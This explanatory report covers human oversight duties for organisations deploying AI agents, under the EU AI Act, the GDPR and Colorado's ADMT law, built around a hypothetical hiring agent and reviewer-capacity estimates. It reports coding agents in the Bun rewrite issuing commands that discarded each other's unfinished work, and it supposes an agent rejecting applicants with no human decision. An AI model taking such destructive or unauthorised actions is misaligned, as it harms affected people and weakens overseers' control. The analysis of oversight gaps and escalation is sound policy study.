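# Human oversight and monitoring duties for organisations that deploy AI agents

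## AI agents, their speed, and the kinds of human oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through software tools, with little or no human input between them. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers, close IT tickets and screen job applicants. In the European Union and several US states, the law requires organisations that use AI in important decisions to put people in charge of it, to monitor it, or to offer human review. The EU's AI Act places such duties on employers that use AI in hiring, although an amendment of July 2026 deferred the dates for these high-risk uses, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. These duties only make sense if somebody can follow what the system is doing, which is harder with agents, mostly because they do so much between human instructions.

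The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that there is no consensus on the definition of an agent. It instead describes common features, such as some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a user's goal. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, applies the simpler test of whether a system has tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. For oversight, the tools matter most. A person has to send a rejection letter drafted by a chatbot, but if the same model has access to the company's mail server, it will send the letter itself unless somebody stops it.

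### A hiring agent at work

Suppose an employer has 400 applications for one job and ten interview slots. A recruiter tells an AI agent to rank the applicants, invite the best ten and reject the rest. The agent's language model turns this instruction into a plan and carries it out through its tools, which here are connections to the applicant database, the interviewers' calendar and the mail server. It opens each application and writes a score into the applicant's record. It then sorts the scores, books the ten slots, and sends ten invitations and 390 rejections.

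An action is one step that reads or changes something outside the agent, such as opening a file or sending an email. Sorting the scores inside the model does not count. The recruiter has typed one sentence, and the agent has taken 1,210 actions: it has opened 400 files, saved 400 scores, made 10 bookings and sent 400 emails.

Commercial products come fairly close to the invented agent. Workday's *Meet Talent Acquisition Agent* (2026) describes an agent that finds and grades candidates, books interviews and briefs the interviewers, while the recruiter "decides who moves forward". According to a Workday datasheet, its recruiting agents engage, screen and schedule candidates automatically, around the clock. X0PA, a recruitment software company whose practice IMDA presents as a case study, keeps human approval at both shortlisting and final selection. The invented agent goes further than either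 company describes, because it rejects candidates without a recruiter's decision.

The company that develops the agent and places it on the market is the provider, or in US state laws the developer. The employer that uses it in its own work is the deployer. Under the AI Act's definitions, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a body that has a system developed for it also counts as a provider. IMDA notes that an organisation that builds and uses its own agents fills both roles. The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to watch the agent and intervene in its work. In practice, this is often the same person who uses the agent to get work done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) centres its argument on this double role. The recruiter, for example, wants the ten interviews booked by Friday and is also supposed to check how the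 agent books them.

The 1,210 actions are not equally serious. Opening a file changes nothing. A wrong booking can be fixed with a second booking, but an email to an outsider cannot be unsent. IMDA uses these two examples to explain reversibility. A mistake can also affect later actions. If the agent misreads an unusual career path, which X0PA trains its users to watch for, the low score lowers the candidate's ranking, and the ranking triggers the rejection. The first visible effect comes three steps after the error.

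### Before, during and after the action

A person can intervene at different points in this chain, and the timing determines what they can still change. Under prior approval ("human in the loop"), the agent waits for a person to accept an action before taking it. Under supervision ("human on the loop"), the agent acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can interrupt. After-the-fact review begins once the action or decision has taken effect.

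| Kind of oversight | When the person acts | What the person can still change | With the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Before the action | Everything, including whether it happens | The recruiter accepts or blocks each rejection email |
| Supervision | While the agent works | The actions still to come | The recruiter sees odd rejections going out and stops the agent |
| After-the-fact review | After the action has taken effect | Its consequences, where these are reversible | A rejected applicant complains and the recruiter reopens the file |

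Most deployers mix these kinds of oversight. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to only observing. At the two levels in between, the agent asks for approval only at significant steps, such as a payment, or only at critical ones, such as deleting a database. Escalation means passing a particular action to a person because a rule or a program has flagged it.

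People can also do part of the oversight before the agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents and grouped the answers by when the oversight took place. Besides monitoring agents as they ran and reviewing their output afterwards, the developers set limits in advance (one kept a list of things the agent must never delete) and drafted plans with the agent. A standing rule is a decision made in advance that a type of action is allowed, forbidden or must be referred to a person. Unlike in prior approval, the person judges a category of actions without seeing the particular action that will later fall under it.

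Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default for approval of each action, but users can turn these requests off. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from prior approval to supervision, in which users watch the agent and step in when needed. That may be right, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how often users failed to notice that they should step in. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assigned small tasks and checked the results, but they rarely watched their agents in real time, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted.

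Two weaknesses of human attention, automation bias and approval fatigue, matter for every kind of oversight. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. For example, the recruiter agrees with a score of 38 out of 100, though the application on the same screen lists ten years in the job. IMDA adds that the bias is stronger when the system has been reliable in the past, so people may oversee a better agent less carefully. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows repeated requests to approve actions, and agents make many such requests. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who keep approving prompts so that the agent can carry on, and who stop paying close attention to what they approve. Automation bias doesn't depend on repetition and can affect even the first decision of the day. Experiments on approval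 can measure how large the two effects are.

### How many reviewers a fleet of agents needs

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer runs out of time. Mitchell and colleagues write that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, and IMDA, which wants organisations to adopt agents, concedes that continuous oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. A simple formula gives the size of the problem:

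reviewers needed = agents × actions per minute × seconds per review ÷ 60

The first two terms give the number of actions that arrive each minute. Multiplying that number by the seconds each review takes gives the review time needed per minute, of which one reviewer can supply 60 seconds.

Suppose a deployer runs 50 agents that each perform 6 actions a minute, and a reviewer needs 8 seconds to check each action. The agents produce 300 actions a minute, which take 2,400 seconds to check, so the deployer needs 40 full-time reviewers to keep up. A single reviewer can check only 7.5 actions a minute, or 2.5% of the total.

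Forty reviewers is a low estimate because it allows for no breaks or busy periods. Agents that work around the clock would need three shifts, or 120 people. Each reviewer would make 3,600 decisions in an eight-hour shift, a workload very likely to cause approval fatigue. Eight seconds is enough to check the address on an email but hardly enough to read a job application. At one minute per review, the same fleet would need 300 reviewers instead of 40.

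The kinds of oversight fail differently when there are too few reviewers. If one reviewer must approve every action in advance, the agents queue, and each completes an action about every seven minutes instead of every ten seconds. This is real oversight, but the deployer loses most of the benefit it bought the agents for. Under supervision, the agents don't wait for approval, and the overseer has to watch five actions a second. If the overseer takes half a minute to notice a fault and stop the agent responsible, that agent will have acted three more times. With after-the-fact review, reviewers can check a sample of actions at their own pace, but too late to stop any that are irreversible.

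Escalation requires far fewer reviewers. If only one action in a hundred goes to a person, 3 actions arrive per minute instead of 300, and checking them takes 24 seconds, or 0.4 of a reviewer's time. One person could handle the whole fleet and spend 20 seconds on each case. However, the other 297 actions a minute take effect before any person has seen them, so oversight depends on whether the right three were flagged. Suppose that one action in a thousand is harmful and that the flagging rule misses a tenth of those. Over an eight-hour shift the fleet takes 144,000 actions, of which 144 are harmful. About 14 of the harmful actions take effect without a human decision, and a second reviewer would not catch them because reviewers see only flagged actions.

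Anthropic found that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls by its customers' agents appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A deployer that escalated exactly those calls would come close to the illustration's share of one in a hundred. But Claude itself classified the calls, and almost half came from software engineering, where agents spend much of their time reading and editing files that they can restore. For the invented hiring agent, 400 of its 1,210 actions are emails to outsiders, which is one in three. Escalating a third of the actions of 50 such agents would take more than 13 reviewers. Dayos, a business automation company in IMDA's case studies, requires an engineer's approval for the roughly 30% of IT tickets that are moderately serious and only partly reversible, and keeps its agent away from another 10% altogether. Tickets are larger units than actions,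 so the figures are not directly comparable, but the share worth a person's time seems to depend heavily on the work.

Bundling actions together does not help much either, because it saves time only to the extent that the person stops looking at individual cases. The recruiter could approve all 390 rejections with one click, and the log would contain one approval. But opening the applications and spending a minute on each would still take six and a half hours.

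### One engineer and 64 agents

A real software project from May 2026 shows similar ratios. Bun is a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once. At peak they wrote some 1,300 lines a minute, and in the busiest hour they saved 695 sets of changes, or about one every five seconds. The finished work added just over a million lines. To read all of it within the 11 days, a person would have had to read 64 lines a minute without sleeping.

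Two further copies of Claude reviewed each change, instructed to assume it was wrong, and the translated program had to pass an existing test suite with more than a million checks. Sumner monitored the process, read a good deal of the code side by side with the original, and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full run, for example, the agents began issuing commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work. Sumner had the instructions rewritten to forbid those commands, so supervision led to a standing rule. Sumner reports 19 known regressions (things that worked before the translation and broke because of it), all since fixed, and estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year by hand.

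Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, but his account is detailed and he is open about the false starts. It is good evidence that one person can direct a very large volume of agent work to a usable result, but weaker evidence about the decisions that oversight laws cover. Bun's test suite could show within hours whether the new code behaved like the old, and the team could correct mistakes before an official release. No comparable test exists for whether a job applicant deserved an interview, and the applicant has already received the rejection by the time anyone questions it.

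An employer with 50 hiring agents can cheaply satisfy the letter of an oversight duty by naming a recruiter as overseer and providing a screen and a stop button. The recruiter will see perhaps one action in forty, or only the actions that a program selects. This raises the question of whether a legal duty to oversee can be more than a formality under these conditions.

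## What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The AI Act applies directly in every EU member state. Article 26 contains most of its duties for deployers, and these cover only high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use as high-risk, as it does for hiring and credit scoring, or if it is a safety part of a regulated product. Article 14 sets out what providers must build into these systems so that people can oversee them. Neither article applies yet, and employers that use AI agents for hiring have until 2 December 2027 to comply. Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already restricts fully automated decisions.

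### Article 26, duty by duty

The European Commission's *Article 26* begins with the instructions for use, which the provider must supply with the system. Deployers must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they follow these instructions when using the system. Under Article 13, the instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it creates risks, and the human oversight measures. Much of what a deployer must do therefore depends on what the provider has written.

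Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26 doesn't define these four terms. For the invented hiring agent, they plausibly mean a recruiter who understands what the scores measure, has practised with the agent, can overrule it without asking a manager, and has enough time and suitable tools. Time is the difficult part because the article doesn't set a minimum number of overseers or a share of actions they must check. A deployer with 50 agents and one reviewer would have to argue that this person has the "necessary support".

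The third duty is to monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions. What happens next depends on what the deployer finds:

- If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay.
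- If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A hiring agent that had rejected applicants because of their age could meet the last of these.

Both duties start when somebody notices the problem. A hiring agent that sends six rejections a minute will have sent 390 after 65 minutes. A recruiter who first checks on it then can suspend it in full compliance with Article 26, but the suspension protects only applicants for later jobs. Banks and other financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by following their own sector's internal governance rules.

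Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as those logs are under their control. Where the provider hosts the agent and holds the logs, the provider has a matching duty. Article 12 requires logging of events relevant to detecting risks and monitoring the system, which is not necessarily every action. If every action were logged, the fleet of 50 agents would produce almost 19 million entries in six months of eight-hour working days. Article 26 does not require deployers to read them all.

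The remaining duties are mostly about information. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, employers must tell the affected workers and their representatives. Deployers that use AI to make or support decisions about people in the listed areas must tell those people, so the 400 applicants would learn of the agent. Deployers that control the input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. These are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. This duty generally does not apply to a private employer with a hiring agent.

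### What Article 14 makes providers build

Article 14, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. An agent that sends rejections therefore needs stronger measures than a program that only sorts applications, even if both rely on the same scores.

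Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to implement, or do both. For the hiring agent, the provider could build in a pause before any email to an outsider, and could specify that the deployer must have a trained recruiter on duty whenever the agent runs. Either way, the system must give the overseer the abilities listed in Article 14(4).

| Point in Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | Example with the hiring agent |
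|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | The recruiter knows that the agent misreads unusual careers and notices a run of low scores |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Training and the screen remind the recruiter that a confident score can be wrong |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows what a score of 38 measures |
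| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter moves a low-ranked applicant onto the shortlist |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | The recruiter presses stop and no further emails go out |

These abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider only has to enable them, so a recruiter may have a working override and never use it. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) object that the list assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents, because people would have to follow an agent's behaviour in real time and be able to halt or reverse its actions. Whether a stop function works in practice is partly an engineering question, but the criticism also applies to point (a), because some agents change as they accumulate memories and feedback. A recruiter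 trained in January may be overseeing a rather different system in June. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

Article 14(5) is much stricter but covers only remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The logs must identify these people. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

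This is prior approval, and the law fixes the number of reviewers. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 leaves the choice between prior approval, supervision and after-the-fact review largely to the provider and the deployer. For example, it does not require a recruiter to approve each rejection.

### Must deployers implement the provider's oversight measures?

Article 14 lets the provider leave some oversight measures to the deployer. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include those measures, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions. However, the Act does not state outright that deployers must implement the measures.

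Gardhouse and colleagues conclude from this that deployers don't have to set up complex oversight mechanisms. In their view, the general duty to follow instructions "does not clearly extend to establishing" them, and the monitoring duty requires only passive observation and suspending use of the system when a risk appears. The only explicit oversight duty left is to assign competent people, which they find strange because deployers are closest to what the system does.

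Suppose the hiring agent's instructions tell employers to have a recruiter confirm every rejection, and an employer turns that step off. Gardhouse and colleagues interpret the Act to mean that the employer may still comply if a qualified recruiter is nominally in charge.

The wording of Article 26 is hard to reconcile with that result. Paragraph 1 requires deployers to use the system in accordance with the instructions "pursuant to paragraphs 3 and 6". Paragraph 3 protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The employer can therefore decide how to implement the measures, such as which recruiter confirms the rejections and from which office, but the wording does not seem to let it omit the confirmations.

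Other provisions support this reading. Under Article 14(3), measures left to the deployer count towards the provider's own compliance. If deployers could ignore them, a provider could satisfy Article 14 by listing safeguards that nobody puts in place. Where Article 27 requires an impact assessment, the deployer must describe how it implements oversight "according to the instructions for use". Recital 91, which is explanatory and not binding by itself, also refers to the people deployers assign to implement the instructions and human oversight.

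The narrower reading still has some support. Paragraph 3 is a "without prejudice" clause, which normally preserves existing rights and duties instead of creating new ones. Legislators gave deployers direct orders about oversight when they wanted to, as with the two-person check. Instructions can also describe a measure without requiring it. If they only mention that the agent has an approval mode, an employer that leaves it off has arguably followed them.

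On balance, the text better supports the stricter reading, under which a deployer must implement the oversight measures that the instructions prescribe. Article 26 does not yet apply, so no authority has had to choose between the two readings.

Even on the stricter reading, the deployer's duty is only as demanding as the provider's instructions. If these require no more than supervision by a qualified person, the employer can comply by appointing one. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the monitoring duty also depends on the instructions. Providers have a commercial reason to require little supervision, since they are selling agents that work without much attention. Article 14 gives them a reason to require more, but its test of what is "commensurate" leaves much room for argument.

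Staffing is the clearest example. A provider might design and test its agent for one overseer per agent, and a deployer might then assign 50 agents to one overseer. Unless the provider's instructions limit the number of agents per person, neither article explicitly rules this out.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act doesn't define "agent", as Nannini and colleagues point out, and it classifies systems as high-risk by their intended purpose, not by whether they are agents. A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by EU safety law, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. It can also be high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement.

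Nannini and colleagues classify common types of agent as high-risk or not according to what they do. A recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejections is high-risk. Agents that process invoices are high-risk only if they also assess people's creditworthiness, and customer service agents only if they feed into credit or insurance decisions. Coding agents that write, test and commit software are generally not high-risk, although other EU rules may apply to the products that contain their code.

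Article 26 therefore does not apply to many office and coding agents, however autonomous they are. Annex III focuses on uses that affect people's rights, safety or access to important services, and most software work is not on the list. An agent that deletes a company's customer database can do expensive damage without being high-risk under the Act. The 64 agents that rewrote Bun would not have triggered any Article 26 duties in the EU.

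A use on the list can still fall outside the category if it poses no significant risk, for example because the system performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment. An agent that only books interview slots might qualify for this exception. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their performance at work. Scoring 400 applicants almost certainly counts as profiling.

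Adding a human decision-maker does not take a system out of the high-risk category either. According to the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement "has no effect" on the classification (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this is because a human reviewer cannot change the purpose and area for which the system is intended, and because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. An agent that ranks applicants remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final choice.

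General-purpose agents are harder to classify, because their providers sell them for almost anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat such a system as high-risk if its documents and marketing present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the agent sorting CVs. Article 26 applies to deployers of high-risk systems, so if the draft is read literally, a company that used such an agent only to book meeting rooms might owe the full set of duties. The Commission probably doesn't intend that, but the general principles in its draft do not rule it out.

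Most providers will presumably exclude high-risk uses clearly, which moves the burden to the customer. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14. Data Protection Report gives the example of creating an agent to sift CVs. The original provider must then normally help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. An HR department that writes a few paragraphs of instructions for an office agent and points it at a folder of job applications could therefore become responsible for designing the oversight, without the vendor's cooperation.

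### Dates, fines and AI literacy

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems under the product route. The regulation attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission had proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. The duties will therefore apply on those dates whether or not the standards are ready, unless legislators change them again.

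The Act also exempts providers and deployers of systems already on the market before the relevant date, and will apply to them only once the system's design changes significantly. A system qualifies if at least one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market before that date. An employer could therefore start using a hiring agent in 2028 and have no duties under Article 26, provided that the product was on the market before December 2027 and its design has not changed significantly since.

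This concession may be less useful for agents than for other software. The recitals of the original Act equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", broadly an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Replacing the underlying language model with a newer one could well qualify, and providers of agents do this often. Public authorities cannot rely on the concession indefinitely, because systems intended for their use must comply by 2 August 2030.

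The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a group with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 regulation extends this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million faces a maximum of €3 million. If an authority can show that appointing an overseer in name only breached the article, the fine could be far higher than the cost of a few more recruiters.

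The AI literacy duty in Article 4 already applies to every organisation that provides or deploys AI. It originally required organisations to ensure, as best they could, that the people who operate AI systems for them had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, organisations only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, and they need not guarantee any particular level. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission had wanted to drop the direct duty, but Parliament kept it in this softer form.

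After the change, overseers of high-risk systems must still have the necessary competence and training. The change matters more for agents outside Article 26. The literacy duty requires a company whose coding agents can delete files to do something to help its developers understand those agents, but it does not require the company to appoint an overseer.

### Guidelines and standards on oversight

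The Act leaves open how much oversight is enough, and the documents meant to clarify this are late. The Commission's classification guidelines were due by 2 February 2026. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission published a draft in May and took comments until 23 June. The guidelines will not bind the courts even when final, and they deal only with whether a system is high-risk.

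According to the draft, separate guidelines will cover the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. The Commission planned to develop these during 2026, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The 2026 regulation also added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidance. That guidance would be the obvious place to settle whether deployers must implement the provider's measures, and perhaps to address how many agents one person can oversee.

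Harmonised standards are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

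The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. According to Nannini and colleagues, it was still a confidential working draft in early 2026 and had not reached public consultation. They expect it to address agents because a standard for Article 14 has to deal with systems that take many steps unsupervised, but they infer this from the law rather than from the draft itself.

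Even a finished standard would help deployers only indirectly. The presumption of conformity covers the requirements for the system, such as those in Article 14, not the deployer's duties in Article 26. An employer could buy an agent that conforms to the standard and still breach the law by assigning an untrained recruiter to oversee it.

There is little guidance specific to agents. Nannini and colleagues found that the Commission's AI Office had published none by early 2026, and that its help desk called its own views on agents "only preliminary". The 2026 regulation does name "Agentic AI", but as an emerging technology in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems.

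### What already binds deployers

For decisions about people, the most important rule in force is Article 22 of the GDPR. It has applied since 2018 to any organisation the GDPR covers, whether or not the AI Act classifies the system as high-risk. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the GDPR's recitals is online recruitment without human intervention.

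The invented hiring agent, which rejects 390 people without a recruiter's decision, falls squarely under this rule. Its employer would need one of three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the employer must also let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An employer would find it difficult to show that automatic sifting is necessary for 400 applications, which a recruiter could read in a working week. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that it may be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands. Consent is also doubtful, because applicants who want the job may not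 feel free to refuse.

An employer can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the decision, but the 2018 guidelines require more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must consider the relevant data. A recruiter who clicks once to approve all 390 rejections would probably not meet this standard. If the recruiter does meet it, Article 22 does not apply, but the hiring agent is still a high-risk system under the AI Act.

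The EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. It argued that it made no decisions, because the lender decides whether to grant the loan. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges were concerned that applicants would otherwise lack protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

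The same reasoning plausibly extends to agents that rank people. If recruiters nearly always follow the hiring agent's ranking, the ranking may be the legally relevant decision, even though a person signs off on each rejection. Automation bias then becomes a legal problem too, because a reviewer who habitually defers to the agent may not count as a human decision-maker. The judgment sets no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score, so an employer that wants to rely on human review would benefit from recording how often its recruiters depart from the ranking, and why.

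In November 2025 the Commission proposed to reword Article 22 of the GDPR, in a separate bill from the one that amended the AI Act. The proposal would turn the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. It would also specify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. That would remove the main objection to the hiring agent's use of the contract exception, although applicants could still demand human intervention afterwards.

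## Human review and appeal under US state laws

The EU AI Act requires deployers to assign people to oversee a high-risk system while it runs. US state laws on automated decisions mostly let organisations use software to make or shape a decision, but a person who gets a bad result can then ask for an explanation and, in some states, human review. For the invented hiring agent, a recruiter would oversee its work as it happens under the EU approach, but would reopen the cases of rejected applicants who complain under the typical state approach.

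Colorado has the most detailed of these laws, *Senate Bill 26-189*. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

### What Colorado's law covers

The Act regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data and produces scores, rankings, recommendations or other output for use in decisions about individuals. Its duties apply when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision in education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. Job applicants count as consumers, so people the hiring agent rejects for a job in Colorado have rights under the Act.

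The exemptions are large. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate statute on algorithms in insurance count as compliant in their insurance business. Most health-care providers and health plans are exempt too, except when they act as employers.

SB 26-189 replaced a broader 2024 law, SB 24-205, which never took effect. Byte Back (2026), a blog by the law firm Husch Blackwell, describes the 2024 law as the first comprehensive state AI statute and says it required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care. Deployers would also have had to carry out impact assessments, adopt a risk management policy and report risks of discrimination to the attorney general. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* lists these among the duties that the new law dropped.

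The 2024 law also contained an appeal, with human review "if technically feasible". SB 26-189 limits review to what is "commercially reasonable", which gives deployers more room to refuse, since having a person read a file is nearly always technically feasible. Dropping the assessments is a bigger change, because they would have made an employer examine its hiring agent even if nobody complained. Under SB 26-189, a review of a decision begins with a request from the person affected.

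### When a score "materially influences" a decision

An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The Act leaves the details to the attorney general. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two tests. Under the stricter one, an output would count as a material influence unless its effect was negligible. Under the looser one, it might not count if independent information had played a significantly larger role.

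Under both versions, if the decision-maker saw the output and the outcome was consistent with it, the state would presume that the output influenced the decision unless the deployer proved otherwise. An interim draft of 6 October chose the looser test and kept the presumption. Crenshaw (2026) responded for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw welcomed the test but objected that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". Crenshaw argued that it would apply even if a trained recruiter independently reached the same conclusion as the software, and that employers would have less reason to pay for human review.

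This has some merit, because a good recruiter and a good hiring agent will agree most of the time. But a recruiter with automation bias also agrees with the agent most of the time, and an outsider can't tell from the results which kind of recruiter reviewed them. Only the employer can show what the recruiter read and for how long, so it seems fair to ask it for that evidence.

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, but they were not yet final in early December. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruitment newsletter, quotes the adopted text, which presumes that the software influenced the decision if it ranks, scores or recommends a person and the deployer reviews that output before or during the decision. To rebut the presumption, an employer can show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the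 necessary time, authority and expertise. Evidence that the employer has decided against the software's output also helps.

In a hiring example from the rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the first name on the ranked list.

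An employer that rebuts the presumption is outside Colorado's Act for that decision, so the applicant gets neither an explanation nor a right to review. This gives employers a reason to review applications properly before they decide. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, by contrast, human involvement does not change a system's high-risk status. The employer using the hypothetical hiring agent can't rebut the presumption because no recruiter reads anything before the rejections are sent.

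### From the notice to the review

Before using a covered system, a deployer must tell people about it, and a prominent notice or link near the application form is enough. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to send the person three things:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the part the ADMT played in it
- a simple way to find out more, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
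- an explanation of the person's rights and how to use them

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required specific reasons. A reference to "internal standards" was not enough, and if a score was a principal reason, the deployer had to disclose the score. In one example, which is similar to the hiring agent, an employer uses ADMT to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. The employer must inform the other 77, but it can add the information to notices it already sends under federal credit-reporting law.

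People need specific reasons for a decision so they can identify what to contest. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, made this argument to the attorney general in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. An applicant who learns only that their score was 38 out of 100 has little basis for an appeal, but one who learns that the agent counted ten years of freelance work as unemployment can send in invoices to show they were working.

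The applicant can then correct factual errors in the data, but not the score itself, and can ask for "meaningful human review". The Act defines this review by five elements, and the August draft added detail to each.

| Element in the Act | Related detail in the August draft | With the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to approve, modify or override the decision | No steering by upper management, and protection from retaliation | The recruiter can add an eleventh interview |
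| Consideration of relevant, available primary evidence | Subject knowledge that matches the seriousness of the outcome | The recruiter reads the application itself |
| Training to conduct the review | Training in objective decisions, the data the system used and the subject matter | The recruiter has learned what the job requires and what the agent looks at |
| No defaulting to the system's output | No help from ADMT during the review | The recruiter can't settle the matter by asking the agent for a new score |
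| Enough information about the output's intended use, limitations, types of input and principal factors | Developer instructions for working out the reasons behind an output | The recruiter knows that the agent misreads unusual careers |

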